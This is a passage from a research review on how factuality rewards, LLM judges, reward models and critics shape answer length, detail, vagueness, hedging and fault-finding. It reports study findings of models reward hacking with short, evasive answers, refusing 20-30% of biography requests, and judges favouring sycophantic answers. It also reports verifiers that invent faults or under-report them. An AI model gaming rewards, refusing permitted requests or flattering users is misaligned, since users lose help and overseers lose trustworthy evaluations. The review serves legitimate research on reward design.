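| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

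With the precision reward, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer and unsupported ones fell by more than half, so the reward did not make the model say less. The answers did become less relevant, as the lower win rate shows. Adding the detail term raised precision and detail but lowered the win rate further. The team read these answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant. The relevance bonus brought the win rate above 50% with little loss of precision.

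The detail bonus in the third row is surprisingly small. Going from 30 supported claims to 38 earns an extra 0.002 points. The paper gives one result per setting, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the change.

Responses did get shorter in the first stage of training, as the team had warned. Training the model to imitate the most precise of ten samples raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision probably caused much of this drop, because a sample with few claims can easily have perfect precision. However, the team had also prompted the model with two handwritten examples, and the model may have copied their length. Training on randomly chosen samples would separate the two effects.

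The team guarded against the same problem when they tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. More precise answers tended to be shorter, so they used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most about 10%. Controlling for length preserved detail, and the resulting model had 25.7 supported claims and a precision of 67.8%. But it didn't keep the answers relevant, and the model's win rate was only 37.8%.

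### Why the answers grew

One possible cause is the "+1" in the reward, which lowers the score of very short answers. This is an inference, because the published comparison has no run that uses $F/T$ instead. The table applies both formulas to three possible answers about Leon Wildes.

| Answer | $F$ | $T$ | $F/T$ | $F/(T+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was an immigration attorney | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
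| The same, plus 20 facts about immigration law | 21 | 21 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| A real biography with three mistakes | 7 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The one-line answer gets the highest possible score under plain precision. With the "+1", it scores lowest, and the padded answer scores much higher. The biography scores lower than the padded answer under both formulas. Selecting samples by plain precision and training on the smoothed version could therefore have opposite effects on the amount of detail, as happened here.

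But the "+1" matters much less once an answer contains more than a few claims. At a precision of 70%, an answer with 5 claims scores 0.58, one with 20 scores 0.67 and one with 40 scores 0.68. The model made about 31 claims per answer after the first stage, and about 40 after training with the precision reward. At constant precision, that increase adds only about 0.005 to the score. The "+1" therefore probably doesn't explain why the answers grew, though it can explain why they did not shrink to a sentence.

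The model's low starting precision may better explain the growth. At 56%, almost any safe general statement raises the average, so a model can improve its score by adding background it knows well. That would also explain why relevance fell.

Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with a tenth as much reinforcement learning and found that detail fell, whereas it had risen in the original study. On biographies, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. On a set of general factual questions, precision rose from 61.9% to 64.7% and supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. The reward barely changed during their reinforcement learning, so the loss of detail may come from the imitation stage, which also cut detail in the original study. Their run doesn't show what the full amount of training would have done.

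Filler, meaning supported claims that do not address the question, appeared in 36% of the retrained model's biographies, and answers with more filler received higher rewards. However, the other methods that produced long answers had filler about as often or more often, so this short run did not teach the model to add it.

### Rewards that did shorten answers

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that answers clearly lost detail. They gave an answer one point if the judge found support for every claim in it and zero otherwise, and deducted up to 0.2 each for bad formatting and thin content. They trained two small reasoning models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, and tested them on questions about a supplied document (FACTS Grounding), biographies (FActScore) and other factual questions (LongFact).

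Multiplying the reported number of claims per answer by the reported share that were correct gives the number of correct claims per answer. The rest are wrong or unsupported.

| Model and test | Correct claims, before → after | Other claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, supplied document | 12.1 → 5.9 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 6.5 |
| MiMo-7B, other questions | 19.7 → 14.4 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
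| Qwen3-4B, supplied document | 7.1 → 4.2 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, other questions | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the model could already answer the questions. On biographies, MiMo-7B's answers lost less than one correct claim each and more than nine bad ones, which most readers would welcome. On the other factual questions, Qwen3-4B lost more than nine correct claims while avoiding two bad ones. The count treats all claims alike, so some of the lost correct claims may have been unimportant.

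Part of the drop on biographies came from refusals. The trained Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of biography requests and MiMo-7B about 20%. In one version of the training, the judge also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. Qwen3-4B's correct claims per biography then rose from 4.8 to 6.1, so even this strict reward does not always reduce the number of correct claims.

Wang and colleagues describe the short, evasive answers as reward hacking and tried two remedies. A bonus for making as many claims as the original model restored the number of claims but gave the lowest accuracy of the versions they compared. A bonus for being more informative than the original model's answer did not increase the number of claims. They suspect the original answers contained so many errors that the judge chose the short ones anyway.

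The same group ran a more controlled comparison in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They changed only the reward and measured coverage directly, using a list of points that a good answer to each question should include. One reward, "support only", gives one point if no sentence fails the check. The other adds the detail and relevance terms from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

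| Model | Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Support, detail and relevance | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 |

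With the support-only reward, the DeepSeek model covered less than half as many required points as before. Early in its training, answers shrank so quickly that the team added a fixed penalty for very short ones. This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that penalizing unsupported claims can make a model leave out things readers need.

The combined reward had opposite effects on how many claims the two models made. Qwen3-4B made more claims than before training but covered slightly fewer of the required points, so its extra claims were mostly about other things. The DeepSeek model made less than half as many claims as before. A bonus for detail evidently does not guarantee detailed answers, and counting supported claims is a poor substitute for measuring coverage.

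### What shorter answers leave out

Researchers had already seen models drop details while being trained to write summaries. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to summarise BBC articles in one sentence. The judge was a classifier that estimates how likely a summary is to follow from its article, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. A second term penalised the model for moving away from the original summariser.

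For the largest model, the share of summaries passing the judge's check rose from 63.9% to 94.7%, and average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. With the weight of the second term doubled, the share reached only 83.2%, and average length was 20.1 tokens. The smallest of the three models learned to write summaries half as long as the human ones.

The team examined 60 cases in which the judge's verdict on a summary changed during training, mostly from fail to pass. The judge rewarded both omission and vagueness. In 27 cases, the model had dropped a detail, such as what the police suspected two arrested people of. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts.

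Human readers still preferred the new summaries. They judged that 78.0% of the large model's new summaries captured what mattered in the article, up from 61.6%, and that 61.0% were concise, up from 35.0%. The original summariser had learned from BBC summaries that often contained information missing from the article, so many of the details the new summaries left out were probably invented. A one-sentence summary is also supposed to be short, so the result may not carry over to answering a medical question.

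Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, got shorter answers mainly on unfamiliar topics. They trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, adding 2 points to the reward for each true fact and subtracting 3 for each false one. A fact is then worth including if it is at least 60% likely to be true. Checking every answer with FActScore during training would have been too slow, so they trained a reward model to predict each answer's total reward.

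They found that a reward model trained on answers by GPT-3.5, a stronger model, scored answers on unfamiliar subjects too highly, because its training data included true facts it could not recognise as true. They got better results from a reward model trained on Llama's own answers, which gave unfamiliar claims low scores because those answers were mostly wrong on such subjects.

With this more cautious reward model, which credits true facts and penalizes false ones, the trained policy produced at least as many true facts as a model given ordinary supervised training, and far fewer false ones, at every level of familiarity with the subject. Its answers became less detailed as the subjects became more obscure. Asked about the television programme "Sam and Friends", the ordinary model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy, while the policy trained with the cautious reward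 model said only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

### Rewards that favour length and falsehood

Judges that don't check facts often push models towards longer answers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B with DPO on pairs of its own answers. In one version, the model itself judged which answer followed the instruction better. In another, the preferred answer was the one with higher factual precision, and a third version used both kinds of pair. The table shows the results for biographies.

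| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Ordinary preferences | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Factual precision only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% |
| Both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% |

Training on ordinary preferences added 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 wrong ones per biography, so only 30% of the added facts were correct. It also made answers to a general set of instructions 64% longer. Training on precision left the biographies with slightly fewer facts, and most of those removed were wrong (2.9 wrong and 1.3 correct per biography).

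On general factual questions, the precision-only version didn't reduce detail. Correct facts rose from 16.7 to 17.5, while wrong ones fell from 29.0 to 19.0. The team used plain precision, without the original FActScore's penalty for answers with fewer than ten facts. But they also discarded pairs in which one answer followed the instruction much better than the other, which probably removed many evasive answers that would otherwise have won.

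The precision-only model still won only 40.8% of comparisons with the model trained on ordinary preferences. Lin and colleagues reported that their complete method, which also changes the supervised training, won 51.2%. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the method with substitutes for components that were never released, they reproduced the gain in precision but measured a win rate of only 37.7%.

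Rewarding coverage without checking for errors can do even more damage. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only to cover a list of required points wrote longer answers with more unnecessary or false content. On a medical benchmark, these answers won 10.6% of comparisons with the untrained model's answers. When the team added a precision term that required each part of an answer to be correct and necessary, answers became shorter, coverage stayed about the same, and the win rate rose to 68.0%.

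## Judges that compare whole answers

Many reward models and LLM judges assess whole answers, without counting claims or scoring steps. No rule sets how many points they deduct for an error, so if they penalise errors, or favour vague, short or cautious answers, they learned to do so from examples.

### How preferences become scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It assumes that every answer has a score $r$, and that the probability of someone preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

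$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices in the data as well as possible.

Suppose annotators pick the vaguer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores then give the vaguer answer a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. The lead is the same whether the annotators spotted errors in the concrete answers or just skimmed them, because the data record only which answer won. Although the annotators' preference was mild, best-of-N selection would always choose the vaguer answer because its score is always higher. A standard reward model also doesn't show how well its training data support a score, as *RewardUQ* (2026) points out, so a lead based on a handful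 of examples looks the same as a well-supported one.

How much an error counts with an LLM judge also depends on the prompt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that asked which response was better, allowed a tie, and requested a brief justification after the verdict. The prompt did not mention accuracy, length or detail. The prompt in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) listed six criteria, including accuracy, and told the judge to ignore length, but it still left the judge to decide how much an error should count.

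### Five features, tested one at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how judges respond to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too much with the user) and vagueness. For each of about 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o wrote a counterfactual pair of answers, one with more of the feature and one with less. They showed the pairs to four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and to three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote.

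The team reports two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the answer with more of the feature. Miscalibration here is the share of pairs in which the judge disagrees with the human majority, not the usual mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A judge can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated if it prefers the longer answer as often as they do but on different questions. Choosing at random would give a miscalibration of about 50%.

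The reward models preferred the vague answer in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on slightly more than half of the pairs. They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and again disagreed with the majority more than half the time. They chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the list in 89.5%, about as often as people did. The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people did so about half the time.

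Across the five features, reward models clearly preferred answers with more of a feature, while people slightly preferred answers with less. The correlation between having more of a feature and being the preferred answer averaged +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

The human evidence on vagueness is narrower than the rest. The questions were about language technology research, which ordinary annotators could not have judged, so three of the paper's authors voted instead. They agreed with one another more on vagueness than annotators did on any other feature. However, they knew what the experiment was about, and specialists reading about their own field probably want more detail than most people do.

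### What retraining changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the preferences away. They took pairs from the reward models' training data in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. This produced between 500 and 1,000 new pairs for each feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over the four reward models.

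| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −30 | −23 | −36 to −9 |
| Jargon | −26 | −17 | −31 to −3 |
| Length | −15 | −3 | −18 to +11 |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +4 | −11 to +19 |
| List formatting | −10 | +5 | −5 to +15 |

Miscalibration on vagueness fell by 22.8 points, and only the intervals for vagueness and jargon exclude zero. The team attributes the slight increases for sycophancy and lists to overcorrection. The reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so training them to penalize both moved them further from human judgement. The models also chose the longer answer much less often after training but disagreed with people about length almost as much as before, which suggests they had learned to favor short answers in general without learning when a long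 one is worth reading.

After retraining, scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. A preference for vagueness is therefore fairly easy to remove, at least in pairs resembling the new training data. But successful retraining doesn't explain where the preference came from.

### Why the vague answers won

The authors suggest that vague statements may be harder to falsify, so people penalise them less when labelling training data. If this is right, labellers' aversion to errors teaches judges to favour answers that commit to less. But the authors did not test this. They did not check whether the concrete answers contained errors, or whether judges preferred the vague answer more often when the concrete one did.

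The training data offer little support for the idea. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, the correlation between vagueness and annotators' choices was about the same as in the experiment, where people liked vagueness much less than the reward models did. Annotators did clearly favour lists and jargon. When only one of two answers was a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

A preference for wide coverage could instead explain the result, given how the team produced the vague answers. Their prompt asked GPT-4o for an overview that "sounds comprehensive" by touching briefly on many aspects of the topic. For the concrete answers, GPT-4o covered the single most relevant aspect in more depth, at roughly the same length. The vague answers therefore lacked substance but were not short, and they made many broad claims. A judge that rewards wide coverage would prefer them even if it did not penalize errors.

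Formatting may also have helped the vague answers. In the paper's example, the question is how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The concrete answer explains what newer language models changed, while the vague one goes through labelled points such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". This makes it look much like a list, and these reward models chose lists in nine out of ten pairs.

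A better test would compare a vague answer with two concrete ones, one correct and one containing a mistake, while keeping the number of topics and the formatting the same. If judges prefer the vague answer only to the mistaken one, they are working as intended. If they also prefer it to the correct one, and do so more often on subjects where they often misjudge facts, the authors' suggestion would look much stronger.

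### A preference for concrete detail

Other experiments found that judges overrate answers with concrete detail. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, call this concreteness bias, the tendency to find an answer more credible because it contains citations, numbers or technical terms. They wrote 80 test cases covering six biases. Each case paired a right answer with a wrong one that had the feature the bias favors, and judges saw each pair in both orders. Except in the tests of length, neither answer was more than twice as long as the other.

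On the concreteness cases, GPT-4o chose the right answer 93% of the time, GPT-3.5 61%, and PandaLM, a small model trained as a judge, 14%. Two of the four reward models made no mistakes. With only 14 cases, the exact percentages mean little, but concrete detail evidently misled weak judges much more than strong ones.

Another group of cases used requests that nobody could fulfil, such as summarising a text the user had forgotten to include. The right answer said less, either asking for the text or admitting the problem, while the wrong one made something up. GPT-4o chose the right answer only half the time, and Mixtral 8x7B chose it 4% of the time.

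Park and colleagues also built OffsetBias, a training set of 8,504 pairs meant to correct these biases. In each pair, the rejected answer contains a serious error but has qualities that judges tend to like. They warn that such a set naturally introduces the opposite bias. This matters for the vagueness result because all four of Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models were trained on data that includes OffsetBias. If the full set was included, it made up about a tenth of the roughly 80,000 pairs. The reward models may have learned to score detailed answers lower from examples in which the detailed answer was usually wrong.

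A small share of the training data can have a large effect. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, added pairs favouring lists to a reward model's training data, equal to 0.7% of the original set. The model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5% of test pairs. They also found that a reward model's preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84% after training on OffsetBias. But GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude favoured vague answers too, so OffsetBias can't fully explain the vagueness result unless the makers of those models happened to use similar data.

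Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, ran a larger test, JudgeBiasBench, on 18 judges. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, then added a feature such as concrete detail to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. The table shows how often a judge that was right about the original pair was wrong about the rewritten one.

| Judge | Longer | More concrete | More confident |
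|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 45.5% | 35.3% |
| Prometheus 7B (trained as a judge) | 51.2% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 10.0% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model, Llama version) | 15.5% | 7.9% | 6.3% |

Stronger judges were again much harder to mislead. However, this experiment could only detect a bias towards concrete detail, because the concrete answer was always the worse one. A judge that disliked concrete detail would have got every pair right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.7% is therefore consistent with its preference for vague answers in the other experiment.

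Judges of answers about images also tend to prefer the more informative answer. In the pairs used in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), the more informative answer was wrong 32% of the time, and judges chose correctly in more than 65% of pairs. When the researchers raised the share of pairs in which the more informative answer was wrong to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. The judges seem to have relied heavily on which answer was more informative.

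A preference for answers that look thorough would explain most of these results, since numbers, citations and an overview of ten aspects of a topic all make an answer look thorough. The evidence so far suggests that several judges from 2024 and 2025 overrate broad, thin answers to technical questions. There is no good evidence that they do so because such answers are hard to fault. Neither JudgeBiasBench nor Lukassen and colleagues' test of judges from 2026 includes answers of this kind.

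### Length

Judges have traditionally preferred longer answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers in several collections. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, a difference of 20%. When GPT-4 judged answers for the AlpacaEval benchmark, the averages were 325 and 239 words, a difference of 36%. The difference was only 13% in a collection for which GPT-4 had first rated truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately. Asking GPT-4 about truth may have weakened its preference for longer answers, but the questions and answers also differed between collections. Longer answers are also often better, so these averages can't show how much of the preference was a mistake.

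More controlled tests show that newer judges differ in whether they prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On its scale, a positive score means the judge preferred the longer version. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score, at +0.44, and the two Gemini 2.5 models scored +0.40 (Pro) and +0.24 (Flash). Claude Sonnet 4, at −0.12, leaned towards the shorter version, and GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used its own measure and found a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 of its judges, so the measured bias also depends on the test.

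Some reward models now penalize length instead of rewarding it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The right solutions averaged 171 words, or 477 in a padded version, and the wrong ones averaged 184. An older model, based on DeBERTa, was no better than chance with the short version but usually chose the right solution when it was padded. Several newer models did the reverse and more often scored a short wrong solution above a padded right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

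Lukassen and colleagues found a similar reversal in the most recent judges. They took questions with two correct answers, one clearer than the other, and padded one of the two. They counted a judge as biased only if padding changed its verdict in clearly more than 5 out of 100 cases, beyond the changes they saw when they sent the same prompt again. When they padded the clearer answer, all five 2026 judges were biased, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Claude 5.5 models. These judges penalise padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. Earlier tests could easily miss this because they usually padded the worse answer, which makes a judge that penalises padding look accurate.

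It's debatable whether this is a fault. The clearer answer originally won only on clarity, and padding may have made it less clear than its rival, so some of the changed verdicts could be reasonable. It's harder to defend ranking a wrong solution above a padded correct one, as some of Fein and colleagues' reward models did.

*Judging the Judges* also compared complete answers with truncated ones. All five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs, including Claude Sonnet 4, despite its preference for concise answers. This suggests that LLM judges can tell missing content from concision when they see both versions side by side. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it might not detect that content is missing.

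Some current judges therefore do prefer shorter answers, but they seem to penalise the padding itself rather than errors. The padding in these experiments was meant to leave the answers just as correct.

### Hedging

In most experiments, judges give a hedged answer, such as "I'm not sure, but it may be Canberra", a lower mark than a direct one, such as "It's Canberra", even though the hedged answer is safer. This suggests that judges don't simply favour answers that are hard to fault.

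Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. In one test, five LLM judges were given a reference answer and decided whether another answer was correct. In another, they chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. The first two columns of figures cover correct answers written by GPT-4.

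| Judge | Accepted when plain | Accepted when hedged | Right response chosen, both plain | Right response chosen, only that one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge to accept more of these answers when they were hedged, but it too penalised hedging when choosing between two responses. Human judges' accuracy on a sample of 100 questions barely changed, from 87.3% with plain answers to 87.0% with hedged ones.

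Adding hedges to one model's responses can reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5's in 58.6% of comparisons. After Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's responses only, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

Reward models can penalize uncertain phrasing even more heavily. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had a reward model score different openings to answers about countries' capitals. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and uncertain ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and uncertain openings implies that a person would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time. The people who labelled the training data showed a much weaker preference. Uncertain phrases appeared in 5.02% of the answers they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose.

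That was the same DeBERTa model that preferred long answers in Fein and colleagues' experiment. It is now old, but Fein and colleagues found that four newer reward models also give hedged answers lower scores. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. When only the correct answer was hedged, the five models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

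They also compared plain wrong answers with hedged wrong ones, which is the most direct test of whether penalising errors leads a judge to favour hedging. All five reward models scored the plain version significantly higher, whereas a judge that penalised firmly stated errors more would have scored the hedged version higher. In a related test, they attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. The correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether it had identified the right answer ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, so these models gave little credit for expressing uncertainty when it was warranted.

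Training probably passes this dislike on to chatbots. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families at different stages of training. The original models used more uncertain phrases than confident ones, and so did a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate good answers. Models trained on human preferences used more confident phrases than uncertain ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the reward model's effect, since other parts of the training may have differed too.

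A judge can reasonably prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one, because the plain answer is more useful. It errs when it prefers a plain wrong answer to a hedged right one, and stronger LLM judges make this mistake less often. In JudgeBiasBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was misled in only 5.9% of pairs when the worse answer was made more confident and the better one less confident. The newest judges may be even less biased against hedging, but Lukassen and colleagues did not test for this bias.

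Judges that compare whole answers mostly penalize hedging. Judges that check individual claims may reward it, because a claim with enough qualifications is hard to mark wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* guards against this by cutting the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond an allowance that grows with the description's length.

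## Critics that list faults and rubrics that subtract points

Judges that compare whole answers don't specify how much an error counts against an answer, but critics and rubrics can. A critic reads an answer and lists its faults, which a developer can count or weigh to get a score. A rubric is a checklist that adds points for some things and subtracts points for others. If explicit penalties make models say less, these judges are a good place to look for the effect.

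### Counting faults

If a judge only subtracts points, for example one for each fault a critic lists, the safest answer is an empty one.

Invented faults add to the penalty on longer answers. If the critic wrongly objects to 5% of correct sentences and each objection subtracts one point, a flawless ten-sentence answer loses half a point on average, and a flawless forty-sentence answer loses two. Weighting faults by severity helps only if the invented ones tend to be minor. The incentive to say less weakens if the critic also lists omissions and subtracts as much for a missing warning as for a wrong one.

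### Bugs caught and bugs invented

OpenAI's CriticGPT, the GPT-4-based critic from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reviews code. To train it, OpenAI needed code with known faults, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

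Contractors had instructions to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoided nitpicks. These aims conflict because critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but longer critiques were also more likely to include an invented one. When the code contained a language model's naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, even though the models invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and invented fewer.

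OpenAI's team added a search step that makes this trade-off adjustable. It samples 28 critiques and scores each by adding a bonus for every passage it comments on to its reward-model score, then picks the highest. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also invent more. The team did not know which balance would be best for training.

CriticGPT was more concise than ChatGPT. At four matching settings of the search, ChatGPT commented on an average of 4, 5, 6 and 7 passages, and CriticGPT on 2, 3, 4 and 5. Without the search, CriticGPT was more precise than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive, which the team attributed partly to its greater caution and partly to its being trained with less computing power. Despite its caution, CriticGPT was both more precise and more comprehensive than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training.

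Shorter code would probably draw fewer criticisms from such a critic, since it has fewer lines to quote. But the team in this study didn't train a model to write code that CriticGPT would criticize less. They used the critic to help people evaluate code, and assumed that catching more bugs would eventually lead to better models.

### A verifier that grades proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model against a critic in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their verifier reads a mathematical proof, summarises its faults and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, one that is sound overall but has minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and one with fatal errors or severe omissions gets 0.

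Leaving out detail would usually not raise a proof's score, because the verifier's instructions treat gaps as faults. Deleting a detail that contains a minor error leaves the score at 0.5. Deletion could raise the score if the error is fatal. If a proof depends on a smaller result and the writer's argument for that result is badly wrong, the whole proof scores 0. If the writer just states the result, the proof scores 0.5, provided the verifier regards the gap as an omitted detail and not a severe omission. The instructions rule out full marks for a proof that relies on a published result without proving it.

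The reward for the proof-writing model also depends on how well it evaluates its own proof. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the self-evaluation for 24%. If the proof is worthless, the model gets no self-evaluation credit for calling it perfect but can get full credit for correctly identifying its faults.

By this formula, a model could earn 0.24 by writing no proof and admitting it. A model that attempts every problem and always claims success earns 1 for a perfect proof and 0 for a worthless one. If those were the only outcomes, this model would do better to write nothing and admit it whenever its chance of success was below 24%. A model that recognises and admits its failures earns at least 0.24, so it loses nothing by trying.

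The trained model still attempted hard problems. Using a large amount of computation to search and check, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition. Human experts graded the proofs and would have marked down missing steps, but their marks do not show whether training made the proofs shorter or longer.

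### Checking the verifier's complaints

At first, the verifier was rewarded only for following the output format and for scoring proofs close to a human expert's score. It could therefore earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the fault. Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the named faults exist and justify the score, then multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the same second model supplied both the reward and the ratings, the improvement in honesty may be smaller than it looks.

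This check covers only the faults that the verifier lists. If it lists none, the second model is instructed to accept that finding "even if there are obvious errors". The verifier still loses reward for scoring a bad proof too highly, but it can list fewer faults in proofs it correctly marks down. The rating can be 1 if every listed fault is real, but it is 0.5 if only some are. Once the verifier has listed one certain fault that justifies its score, adding another that is 90% likely to be real lowers the expected rating from 1 to 0.95. The published rules give no extra credit for a complete list.

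Running the verifier many times partly makes up for this. For the hardest problems, the search stopped early only when a proof passed all 64 checks. If each check had an independent 10% chance of catching a particular error, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But checks by the same model are probably not independent, since a model that misses an error once is likely to miss it again.

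### Critics that play safe

Critics can report too few errors even before they are penalised for false alarms. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to criticise its own solutions. After training only on examples, the model marked 4% of its answers as wrong, when 27% were. After further training that also rewarded accurate criticism, it marked 21% as wrong, when 29% were.

*Critique-RL* (2025) examined critics that were rewarded indirectly, based on another model's original and revised answers. Some became too conservative and encouraged the other model to leave its answers alone, while others became too aggressive.

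Developers can shift this balance by changing the critic's rewards. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) gave a critic 0.8 points for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and 0.6 for correctly approving a right one. With these rewards, a critic should reject any answer it considers more than 43% likely to be wrong. With equal rewards, the threshold would be 50%. As expected, the critic's approvals became more reliable, but it approved fewer of the right answers.

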